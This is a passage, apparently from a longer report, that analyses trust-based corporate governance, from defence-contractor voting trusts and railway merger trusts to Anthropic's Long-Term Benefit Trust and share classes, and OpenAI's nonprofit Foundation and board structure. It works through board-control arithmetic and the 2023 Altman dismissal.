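Suppose a French company buys an American radar maker that works on secret Pentagon contracts. The French company now elects the radar maker's directors, who choose the managers who handle the secrets. A promise never to interfere is not enough under the current Code of Federal Regulations. A company is considered under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign party could use its power in a way that exposes classified information or harms classified work. The power to influence the election of a single director can count, even if the foreign party has never used it.

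A defence contractor with a foreign owner cannot hold the security clearance it needs until it deals with the owner's influence. The remedies range from a simple board resolution to a voting trust or proxy agreement, which Corporate Compliance Insights ranks among the more intrusive. According to *Defense Industrial Security*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, a contractor with a foreign majority owner had to accept a voting trust, a proxy agreement or a special security agreement. The special security agreement is the mildest of the three because it leaves the owner a voice on the board.

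Under a proxy agreement, unlike a voting trust, the French company keeps its shares and hands over only the votes. The Defense Security Service, the Pentagon office that then supervised contractors' security, called the two "substantially identical" in its guidance, *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*. Under either arrangement, three US citizens with security clearances and the government's approval exercise the rights of ownership independently of the foreign owner. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) said the owner gave up "most ownership rights".

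The owner keeps the profits and can usually keep a say over a few decisions that could destroy its investment, such as selling most of the business, merging it, dissolving it or filing for bankruptcy. This reverses the roles in a veto share, because the owner holds the veto while the trustees run the company.

In exchange, the radar maker can bid for classified contracts on the same terms as an American-owned rival. The guidance places no restrictions on its access to classified information. The owner accepts the trustees because it values the contracts more than the votes.

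The most striking difference from AIG is that a contractor's trustees must sit on the company's board, which AIG's trustees were not allowed to do. The AIG rule fits a fear that government appointees would start running an insurance company. At the radar maker, the danger is a quiet request from Paris to an engineer or manager, and trustees who met only to elect directors would have little chance of hearing about it. As directors, they see the contracts and can act at the next board meeting. This avoids much of the delay that Larkfield's trustees face, but it also leaves no separate group of trustees to watch the board.

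The government oversees these arrangements instead, through regular reviews by security officials. An owner can generally dismiss a trustee only for serious misconduct and with official consent. If the arrangement fails, the government can withdraw the company's clearance, and the company then loses the contracts that depend on it. Few purpose trusts have an enforcer that knows the company so well, or a penalty that would harm it so quickly. The trustees are needed only as long as the foreign ownership and the classified work continue, so the owner can end that need by selling the company or giving up the contracts.

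This model works partly because the purpose is narrow. An official can check whether a foreign owner has seen a secret document, but would find it much harder to check whether trustees were keeping a company's products safe or benefiting humanity.

### Railways waiting for permission to merge

American railways use voting trusts for a shorter time and a more commercial purpose. A company may not take control of a second major railway without approval from the Surface Transportation Board, a federal regulator whose review can take more than a year. The seller's shareholders do not want to wait that long for a deal that the regulator may forbid, so the buyer pays them at once and puts the shares in a trust under an independent trustee. The purchased railway carries on under its own management. If the Board approves the merger, the buyer receives the shares. If it refuses, the shares must be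 sold.

The trustee's public task is to keep the buyer from taking control early. Federal guidelines therefore call for the trust and the choice of trustee to be irrevocable while the trust lasts. The trustee has no mission to improve the railway or protect its customers.

In 2021 Canadian Pacific and Canadian National competed to buy Kansas City Southern, an American railway with lines into Mexico. Both proposed voting trusts. The Board approved Canadian Pacific's in May but unanimously rejected Canadian National's on 31 August. Kansas City Southern then dropped its deal with Canadian National and returned to Canadian Pacific.

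The main reason was that the two proposals faced different tests. Kansas City Southern was the smallest of the major railways, and an exemption let the Board judge the Canadian Pacific deal under its older merger rules. Under those rules, the trust essentially had to prevent Canadian Pacific from taking control early. The Board reviewed Canadian National's deal under stricter rules from 2001, which also required the trust to be in the public interest.

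An independent trustee could not settle that second question. Canadian National would own all the profits of a railway that competed with some of its own lines, so it would have less reason to compete hard while it waited for a decision on the merger, even if it never spoke to the trustee. The Board also worried about the damage if it later refused the merger and a heavily indebted Canadian National had to sell. The trust did nothing about Canadian National's incentives, even if Kansas City Southern's managers would still have every reason to compete, as supporters of the trust could argue. The Board did not think the public benefits outweighed the risk that Canadian National would compete less.

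Canadian Pacific completed its purchase of Kansas City Southern on 14 December 2021 and placed the shares in a trust, with David Starling, a former chief executive of the railway, as trustee. The Board approved the merger in March 2023, and Canadian Pacific took control on 14 April, after the shares had been in trust for sixteen months.

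## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the board it elects

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The company created its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) voluntarily, and nobody in government supervises it, whereas federal officials supervise the trustees of defence contractors and merging railways. The trust's purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, is also much wider than theirs. Its position has changed a good deal since it began work in 2023. It now elects a majority of the board, but it probably cannot choose that majority alone.

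### The 2023 design

The plan dates from 2021, when Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in it. The result was a Delaware purpose trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. When a later funding round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock and gave all of it to the trust. Investors also got a director of their own in that round.

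The board then had five seats. The trust would elect one director at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any case. The company said it started slowly because it wanted to be able to correct an untested structure and because it thought a young company works best when few people have to agree.

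The charter also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company or its business. A separate agreement lets them ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, the company may refuse in some circumstances, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

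Because the trustees can request resources, they need not rely entirely on what managers choose to tell them. But advance notice does not give them the power to block a decision, and they may learn of a dangerous one too late to replace any directors. The company also decides first whether a request is unreasonable, and a trustee who suspects managers of hiding something would be asking those managers for the evidence.

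### When the trust's appointees became a majority

The trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, within the four-year limit, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced the new majority along with his appointment, and Asia Today's *클로드 개발사 앤트로픽, 제약사 노바티스 CEO 이사 선임…AI·건강 시너지* dates the announcement to the 14th.

By then the board had seven members. The other six were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, which had invested in Anthropic; Jay Kreps; Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Since the Amodeis were founders and Razavi came from an investor, the trust probably elected the other four, Narasimhan, Kreps, Hastings and Liddell.

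The trust's appointees may not have held their majority for long. Jay Kreps appears to have left the board in May, which would have left them with three of the six remaining seats, enough to block a resolution but not to pass one on their own.

### The five share classes

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Bercea reported in *Anthropic IPO*, citing the final prospectus, that the company and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, about 7% of the 13.22 billion shares due to be outstanding afterwards.

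Those buyers received Class A shares, one of the five classes in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the table, "general matters" are matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of every director outside the Class T group.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
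| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors; no vote on general matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

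Class T, F and E shares carry votes but no financial rights, while Class N shares carry financial rights but no votes. Class T had a small financial claim in 2023 but no longer does. The trust now holds a single Class T share, which the five trustees vote as a unit and cannot sell.

Class N stock keeps Anthropic's largest suppliers from voting. Amazon was due to hold Class N shares equal to 14.6% of the company after the listing, and seven companies were buying another $26 billion of Class N stock at the same time, with Google and NVIDIA taking about $10 billion each. Bercea reported that Anthropic has also committed to buy at least $110 billion of computing capacity from Amazon and about $121.3 billion from Google. These companies can still put pressure on Anthropic as suppliers. When one of them sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to voting Class A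 shares.

### Why new shares do not dilute the founders

Most founders lose voting power as their company sells stock. Anthropic's founders do not, because their Class F share has no fixed number of votes. It always carries 50.1% of the total. If V stands for everyone else's votes and F for the votes on the Class F share, then

F ÷ (F + V) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × V ≈ 1.004V.

If the other shareholders have 1,000 votes between them, the Class F share carries about 1,004. If the company then sells new shares with another 500 votes, the Class F share rises to about 1,506 and the founders still have 50.1% of the votes. An investor who held 100 votes throughout falls from 5% of the total to 3.3%, because the other shareholders absorb all the dilution.

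The 50.1% applies to all the votes that exist, whether or not anyone casts them. If holders of half the other votes stay away, the founders have about 1,004 of the 1,504 votes cast, or 67%. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* adds that the founders would keep about 22% of the Class A shares. If they voted those shares the same way as the Class F share, they would control about

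50.1 + (0.22 × 49.9) ≈ 61%

of all votes on general matters. Astera puts the founders' total at 51.1%, which does not fit the terms of the Class F share.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide. Dario Amodei could therefore be outvoted. He owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

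According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the founders' majority extends to votes on mergers, and Anthropic warned investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid harder.

### The seven board seats

Holders of Class F and Class A shares vote together to elect three of the seven directors. Two are Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. The third had not yet been named in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders have more than half the votes, so they can fill all three seats regardless of what the public shareholders want. The plan has no equivalent of the investors' own seat from 2023.

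Class T directors hold the other four seats. Narasimhan, whom the trust appointed, is one of them, and Hastings and Liddell are very probably two more.

Accounts differ about who controls the last of the four directors. Reuters reported that the trust elects all four. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewrite of an Associated Press story, reports that the trust elects three directly and nominates the fourth, a seventh board member whose vote could break a tie. Appointing or removing this director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

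The two accounts are compatible if the seventh director is a Class T director whom the trust elects with the committee's consent. Reuters would then have counted the seats correctly but omitted the consent requirement. The cover of the registration statement supports this reading. It describes the trust as "generally" having authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, and a drafter would have little reason to include that word if there were no exceptions. The rewritten story is imprecise in places, and it rounds the founders' 50.1% up to 51%, but an editor is unlikely to have added a consent requirement by mistake. The trust therefore most likely chooses three directors alone and needs the committee's consent for the fourth.

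Under the 2023 plan, the trust alone would have chosen three of five directors, a majority of the board. It now chooses three of seven, a minority, and the founders also choose three.

Suppose the trustees conclude that the chief executive is hiding a serious danger in a new model. At Larkfield, three directors loyal to the trustees could dismiss the chief executive by three votes to two. At Anthropic, the trust's three directors would probably face three elected by the founders, including the chief executive and his sister, so the seventh director would decide. If that director sided with the founders, the trust would have to go to the nominating committee to find a replacement. If the seat were empty, a tie would leave the chief executive in place. The trust's three directors could not hold a meeting by themselves, because Delaware's default rule requires four directors to be present on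 a board of seven.

The founders have a similar problem because they cannot remove the trust's three directors or choose the seventh without the trust. A policy that needs the board's approval would fail if those three and the seventh director opposed it. So the trust can often stop the board from acting, but to make the board act, it needs the vote of a director acceptable to the founders' committee.

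### The controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq normally expects listed companies to have independent directors choose their board candidates. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The founders' 50.1% would not be enough, since it does not extend to the four Class T seats.

Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, according to a Reuters story published by KSL. A company's president normally could not serve there because she is not independent of management. Anthropic has the exemption because of the trust's power over the board. If the seventh director needs this committee's consent, the exemption lets a founder help restrict that power.

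The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but Daniela Amodei does. The prospectus listed her with about 241 million Class A shares, which may include some options and were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would still leave her with about $4 billion. Her stake doesn't show that she would put money ahead of safety, and she has less reason to do so than most executives because she intends to give away most of her shares. But the original plan was to give control of the board to people who had nothing to gain from the share price, and her place on the committee departs from that plan.

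### What the trust is known to have done

The trust's best-documented acts are appointments. It appointed Narasimhan to the board and almost certainly several of his colleagues. It has also appointed new trustees. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained of the five original trustees by October 2026. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined after them and had also left by then. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research institute, has joined, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, followed in July 2026.

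Anthropic announced on 21 October, five days before it made its registration statement public, that the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs had become a trustee, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported. His appointment brought the trust to four members and left one seat vacant, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

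The trust also gives advice, which is much harder to trace. Anthropic says the trust selects directors and advises the board and leadership on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce the risks. The trustees would be expected to advise on decisions like the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Anthropic restricted access to the model, which was unusually powerful in cybersecurity, for safety reasons.

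An unnamed insider's account of the trustees' private advice about Mythos would be much weaker evidence than an announced appointment, which is a matter of record. Even an accurate account might not show whether the advice changed anything, since managers may already have decided to restrict the model. Anthropic described a similar decision as its own in the draft prospectus, where it said it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety.

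Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company applies as its models become more capable. The company consults the trust about changes to the policy, but the board approves them. The trustees have also received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, the trust's appointees were two months away from a majority on the board. Other directors held at least half the seats, so the trust did not yet control the board. The trustees could have objected or replaced the directors they had appointed, but they could not have blocked the new policy by themselves.

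### The company's case for the design

Anthropic argued in 2023 that ordinary corporate governance serves outsiders worse as externalities grow, because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. An externality is a harm to someone who has no contract with the company, such as the victim of a cyberattack that used an AI model. Unlike a customer, the victim had no chance to negotiate with the company or refuse its terms. Public benefit corporation status gives outsiders no power over directors, and the trust was supposed to supply some by acting as "a different kind of stockholder".

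Anthropic expected safety and commercial success to support each other most of the time. It did not want the trust involved in ordinary business and saw it mainly as a safeguard for extreme events. For example, the trust could make sure leaders had good reason to test a model for catastrophic risks rather than rush it to market. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the arrangement to others.

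In the prospectus, Anthropic justified the founders' Class F share with a different argument, describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It admitted that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests, even in the long term. All seven founders have stayed together for five years, which is some evidence for the company's confidence in them.

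Anthropic's leaders also wanted to avoid a crisis like the one at OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back five days later. During the weekend after the dismissal, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

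Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said however in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that a crisis like OpenAI's was possible at Anthropic. The consent requirement for the seventh director makes one less likely, because the founders' committee can refuse a candidate who seems ready to join the trust's other directors against the chief executive. That may reassure investors who remember OpenAI, but it should worry anyone who wants the trust to be able to act against the founders.

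### What the critics say

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on issues such as AI safety only up to a point. He compared its position with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, in which Twitter's directors had to choose between resisting Musk and fulfilling their duty to accept his high price. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its board could have been required to consider more than the price.

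The Twitter example shows how the legal form can help directors who already want to resist a bidder. It is less useful for judging the trust, because Anthropic's founders can defeat a hostile bid with the Class F share. While they hold that share, the trust adds little protection against outside investors. The trust matters most when the trustees disagree with the founders, and controlling only three seats is a serious weakness in that situation.

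In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, draws a similar conclusion from the registration statement. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and notes that they can overrule the trust with the employees' support. He expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left, but thinks it still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

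The trustees' backgrounds partly support him. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, but the four serving in October 2026 had made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. Stubbs has written about how models used in research may give different answers to the same question, but this is not closely related to preventing a catastrophe. A defender could reply that the trustees' main job is to choose good directors and that they can ask specialists for advice. This is reasonable as long as the trustees know when they need a specialist, but a trustee who does not understand a technical report may miss the problem.

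Some of the technical oversight could come from the board instead. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, discuss making a board committee on security and safety mandatory at AI start-ups. Anthropic has set up a safety and risk committee voluntarily, and in October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has spent years getting new medicines through strict safety regulation, which is probably the most relevant experience on the board outside the founders. A committee of directors can also examine a model before its release, while the trust mostly acts by changing the directors. But a board can usually abolish a committee that it wasn't required to create.

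Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes expensive. She also worries that leaders surrounded by people who believe their work benefits humanity may not ask how to measure that benefit. Financially independent trustees could help with her first concern, since they lose no money when a product is delayed. They would help with the second only if they brought in views the company's leaders did not already share. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. The trustees now choose their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive.

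## OpenAI's nonprofit as holder of the controlling votes

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives the trustees' job to the directors of a charity. Larkfield's founder could do the same by giving her trust share to a nonprofit corporation, whose directors would then choose three of Larkfield's directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and usually only its own directors and the state attorney general, not its donors, can sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

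OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donations could not pay for the research, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation, and investors accepted a cap on their profits of up to 100 times their investment. At 100 times, the cap on Microsoft's $13 billion investment would have been $1.3 trillion.

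### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had more direct power than Larkfield's trustees. It could dismiss the chief executive itself, and no investor had a vote on the matter.

The board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, which surprised the staff. Helen Toner, then a director, later said the aim was to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission.

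Over the weekend OpenAI's executives tried to bring Altman back, and Microsoft was central to the negotiations. By Sunday the talks had stalled over the future of the board.

On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft assured them it had jobs for all of them. Meanwhile, outside investors were backing out of a plan to buy employees' shares, and some considered writing down their own stakes to zero.

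Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday 22 November. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, and their replacements came mainly from senior posts in government and the technology industry.

No law required the directors to take Altman back. But if they had refused, they would have controlled a company with hardly any staff, and its main supplier of computing power would have employed the people who left. They might have concluded that reinstating him served the mission better, even if they still thought the dismissal was right.

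### When staff and financiers can leave together

Neither OpenAI's employees nor Microsoft could have forced the board to give in so easily alone. Employees who left on their own would have needed someone to pay for an enormous amount of computing. Microsoft had the computers, but it would have struggled to replace OpenAI's research without the employees. Together they could have rebuilt much of OpenAI elsewhere within months, and the nonprofit's legal rights over the company did not let it make the employees stay.

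The same threat would work against trustees who only elect directors. Suppose Larkfield's trustees replace their three directors, and the new board dismisses the chief executive. The engineers object, and the chip maker that supplies Larkfield's sensors offers to hire them all. The trustees still hold the trust share, but Larkfield soon has nobody to design its pumps. They may even be in a weaker position than OpenAI's board, because they need two steps to remove a chief executive and their opponents can organise after the first.

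Trustees can also use their power more quietly, for example by filling a vacancy with a tougher director, and few engineers would resign over that. A trust is about as vulnerable to staff resignations as OpenAI's nonprofit in an open confrontation, but less so when it changes the board gradually. Anthropic faces the same risk because its largest suppliers can hire its staff even though they have no vote.

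### The "amoral drift" argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses these events to make a general argument against both companies' designs. Hart and Zingales blamed amoral drift mainly on takeovers. The chapter applies their idea to private companies with few outside shareholders and identifies the main danger as "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in future profits.

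A young AI company cannot afford to pay top researchers and cloud providers entirely in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays them partly in equity. Employees paid only a salary would usually prefer a stable company, but those who own shares gain a great deal if a risky product succeeds. In February 2024 OpenAI's employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. Unlike ordinary shareholders, employees can also cripple the company by leaving, so the chapter concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic may have guarded against the wrong group.

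The chapter considers paying employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, with an outside body like Anthropic's trust measuring the results. That would give staff a reason to support a cautious board. However, these shares typically pay out after three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. Another idea is to raise money through bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and use the cash to pay people who would otherwise demand equity, but few investors would buy enough of these bonds.

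The argument about leverage is convincing, but the chapter says it can only speculate about why people acted as they did. OpenAI's employees may have threatened to resign because they wanted to protect their shares, trusted Altman more than the directors, or thought the board had acted recklessly. Only the first of these motives is amoral drift.

Fried and Reiter worry more about guardians with too much power. They cite Ben & Jerry's, where, according to their abstract on LexBlog, the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. If Fried and Reiter are right, employees and investors who can leave are a useful check on directors whom nobody else can remove.

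The best counterargument to the chapter comes from events after its publication in early 2025. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and give the nonprofit a "significant" stake, a plan the chapter described as a spinoff. Investors had strong reasons to want a more conventional company. For example, SoftBank's approval of $22.5 billion in funding depended on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Investors got ordinary shares without a profit cap, but the nonprofit kept control after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Financial pressure did not decide everything once a public authority could object. The chapter allows for this, because it ends by warning the public not to rely on private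 arrangements for serious AI risks.

### What the Foundation received in 2025

When OpenAI restructured on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

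The Foundation also holds a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. It pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies that the whole company was worth about

130 ÷ 0.26 = $500 billion,

so the warrant would need a value above $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. The further the price rises past that point, the more shares the Foundation gets.

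The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock called Class N and does not depend on any of this equity. Class N is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps the Class N stock. The board can also remove directors, at any time according to OpenAI. The memorandum does not use the word "sole" for removal, so other shareholders may have some part in it.

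The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can

- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- merge in a way that its charter treats as a liquidation, or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N shares, or create most kinds of new share that could vote for directors;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N shares for harm, including through a merger.

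These rights close most of the gaps in Larkfield's charter, because the Foundation can block a sale of the business or a merger that would eliminate its special shares. The threshold for asset sales is also lower than Delaware's usual "all or substantially all", which makes it harder to sell the company a piece at a time.

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft will keep access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 but has lost its exclusive rights as a cloud provider. OpenAI can now use several cloud suppliers, so a repeat of November 2023 would probably require more of them to cooperate.

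### The safety committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can act much faster than trustees who must first replace directors. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract effectively gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests.

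Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits on the Foundation's board. He also observes meetings of the company's board and receives the same regular information as its directors. He can therefore learn about a dangerous model early without having a vote on the board of the company that would sell it.

The committee's authority comes from a decision the nonprofit's board made in September 2024. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes that authority, but the memorandum does not require his permission. A committee that halted a profitable model might therefore have to rely on directors who also run the company.

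### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that one of those seven would leave the company's board within a year, but six of the eight would still serve on both.

Because the two boards overlap, the Foundation's directors would mostly be using their power of removal on one another. If five of them think the other three are neglecting safety, they can vote to remove those three from the company's board. But if all of them make the same mistake, only Kolter and the one other outsider are left to correct it. Altman also has a vote on the board that appoints the directors who supervise him.

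OpenAI justifies the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. The chapter suggests that the 2023 board was too far from the business to see how staff and Microsoft would react, and directors who attend both sets of meetings are less likely to be surprised. The trustees of a defence contractor also sit on its board, but security officials check their work regularly. OpenAI's directors must take annual training on their separate duties, but this is a much weaker safeguard because the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it.

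### Trust and nonprofit compared

The table sets Anthropic's trust, as it stood around the company's listing, beside the OpenAI Foundation as the 2025 agreement set it up.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | None | 26% of the equity at the start, plus a warrant |
| Overlap of persons | No known trustee is a director | Seven of eight directors sat on both boards at the start |
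| Attorneys general | No routine role | Notice, information and regular meetings in California |
| Power over the board | Probably elects three of seven directors alone, and a fourth with consent | Appoints all directors |
| Ease of change | A supermajority of shareholders can act without the trustees | The Foundation's board can agree to weaken its own rights after giving 21 days' notice |

The Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trustees, but its financial interest makes that power harder to use against the company. Its equity was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, with rights to more shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that this made it the largest charity in the United States.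 It gave away about $41 million in 2025, while a 1% fall in the share price would cost it $1.4 billion, 34 times as much. Its directors could honestly believe that delaying a product would harm the charity's work, a reason to hesitate that Anthropic's trustees don't have.

The nonprofit does best on outside supervision. California's attorney general must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in its Class N rights. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Senior people from the company must be available to his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The notice gives him no power to veto a change, so he would probably have to go to court to stop one, but he would have much better information than most enforcers of a purpose trust.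 He also has no stake in OpenAI's profits, whereas Anthropic and its shareholders enforce Anthropic's trust.

The Foundation can also get more help from the company than Anthropic's trust can. OpenAI must provide the research, technology and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree over what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides, while Anthropic can refuse some of its trustees' requests. The right would be more useful if a larger share of the Foundation's directors did not also sit on the company's board.

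### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival AI business, sued in 2024 over what he called the betrayal of the nonprofit's mission. He asked for $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed those claims. An antitrust question remained open, as SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal.

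The restructuring therefore survived, but the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its duty to the charity. The verdict is not evidence that the new structure protects the mission well, and it leaves the attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to defend that mission.

OpenAI applied confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. It said some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company, but that it wanted the option of going public (Los Angeles Times, *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future*, 2026). Greg Brockman, its president, said in November that it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, narrowed this to the first half of 2027.

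No change to the Foundation's rights appears to have been announced by early December 2026. Selling new shares would reduce its percentage of the profits, but it would still appoint all the directors through Class N. OpenAI's need for money is a greater risk to the Foundation's control. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its most recent quarter and cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to Exame. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reported that the company has also committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade and that its investors have become more worried about its finances. If new investors demanded weaker Class N rights in return for their money, the Foundation's board would have to choose between the funding and its control, and California's attorney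 general would have three weeks to respond.

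## How trustees are chosen, and what removal only for cause requires

Trustees' votes protect a public purpose only if the trustees are willing to use them. Larkfield's trustees may have to act against a chief executive they like, at a company that pays their fees. Whether they do will depend on who chose them, what they stand to gain and who can dismiss them.

### Who chooses

Suppose Larkfield's founder chooses all five of the trust's trustees. She knows who understands her promise, and investors couldn't fill the trust with their allies. But she is also likely to run the company, and trustees who owe her their positions may be slow to replace directors who protect her. Anthropic's trust began in a similar way, with the company's board choosing the first five trustees after a year-long search, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

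Anthropic's sitting trustees now elect their successors. This keeps the choice away from investors and lets people who know the job judge the candidates. It can also perpetuate the group's mistakes, because three of five trustees who think alike can fill every vacancy with someone who agrees with them. The trustees must consult the company first, so although it has no veto, it hears every name in advance and can argue against the candidates it fears. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the trust agreement may contain further selection rules that are not public.

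Letting a public authority choose the trustees can break up a closed circle of this kind, and it suits a trust whose purpose an official can check, such as keeping secrets from a foreign owner. One risk is that the authority will choose people with ties to it. For AIG's trustees, the New York Fed picked three people who had held posts in the Federal Reserve System. Another risk with an AI company is that a government that buys its models, or wants them for its armed forces, has interests of its own. A founder could instead ask a court or a national academy to choose, if one would agree to.

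Larkfield's patients could also elect the trustees. If 4% of 200,000 patients voted, 4,001 votes would win a two-candidate contest, and a rival or Larkfield itself could organise that many.

A lottery is harder to rig. Suppose the draw is from a large pool of qualified people, 20% of whom would side with the company whatever the evidence. The chance that at least three of the five trustees come from that group is

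10(0.2³)(0.8²) + 5(0.2⁴)(0.8) + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

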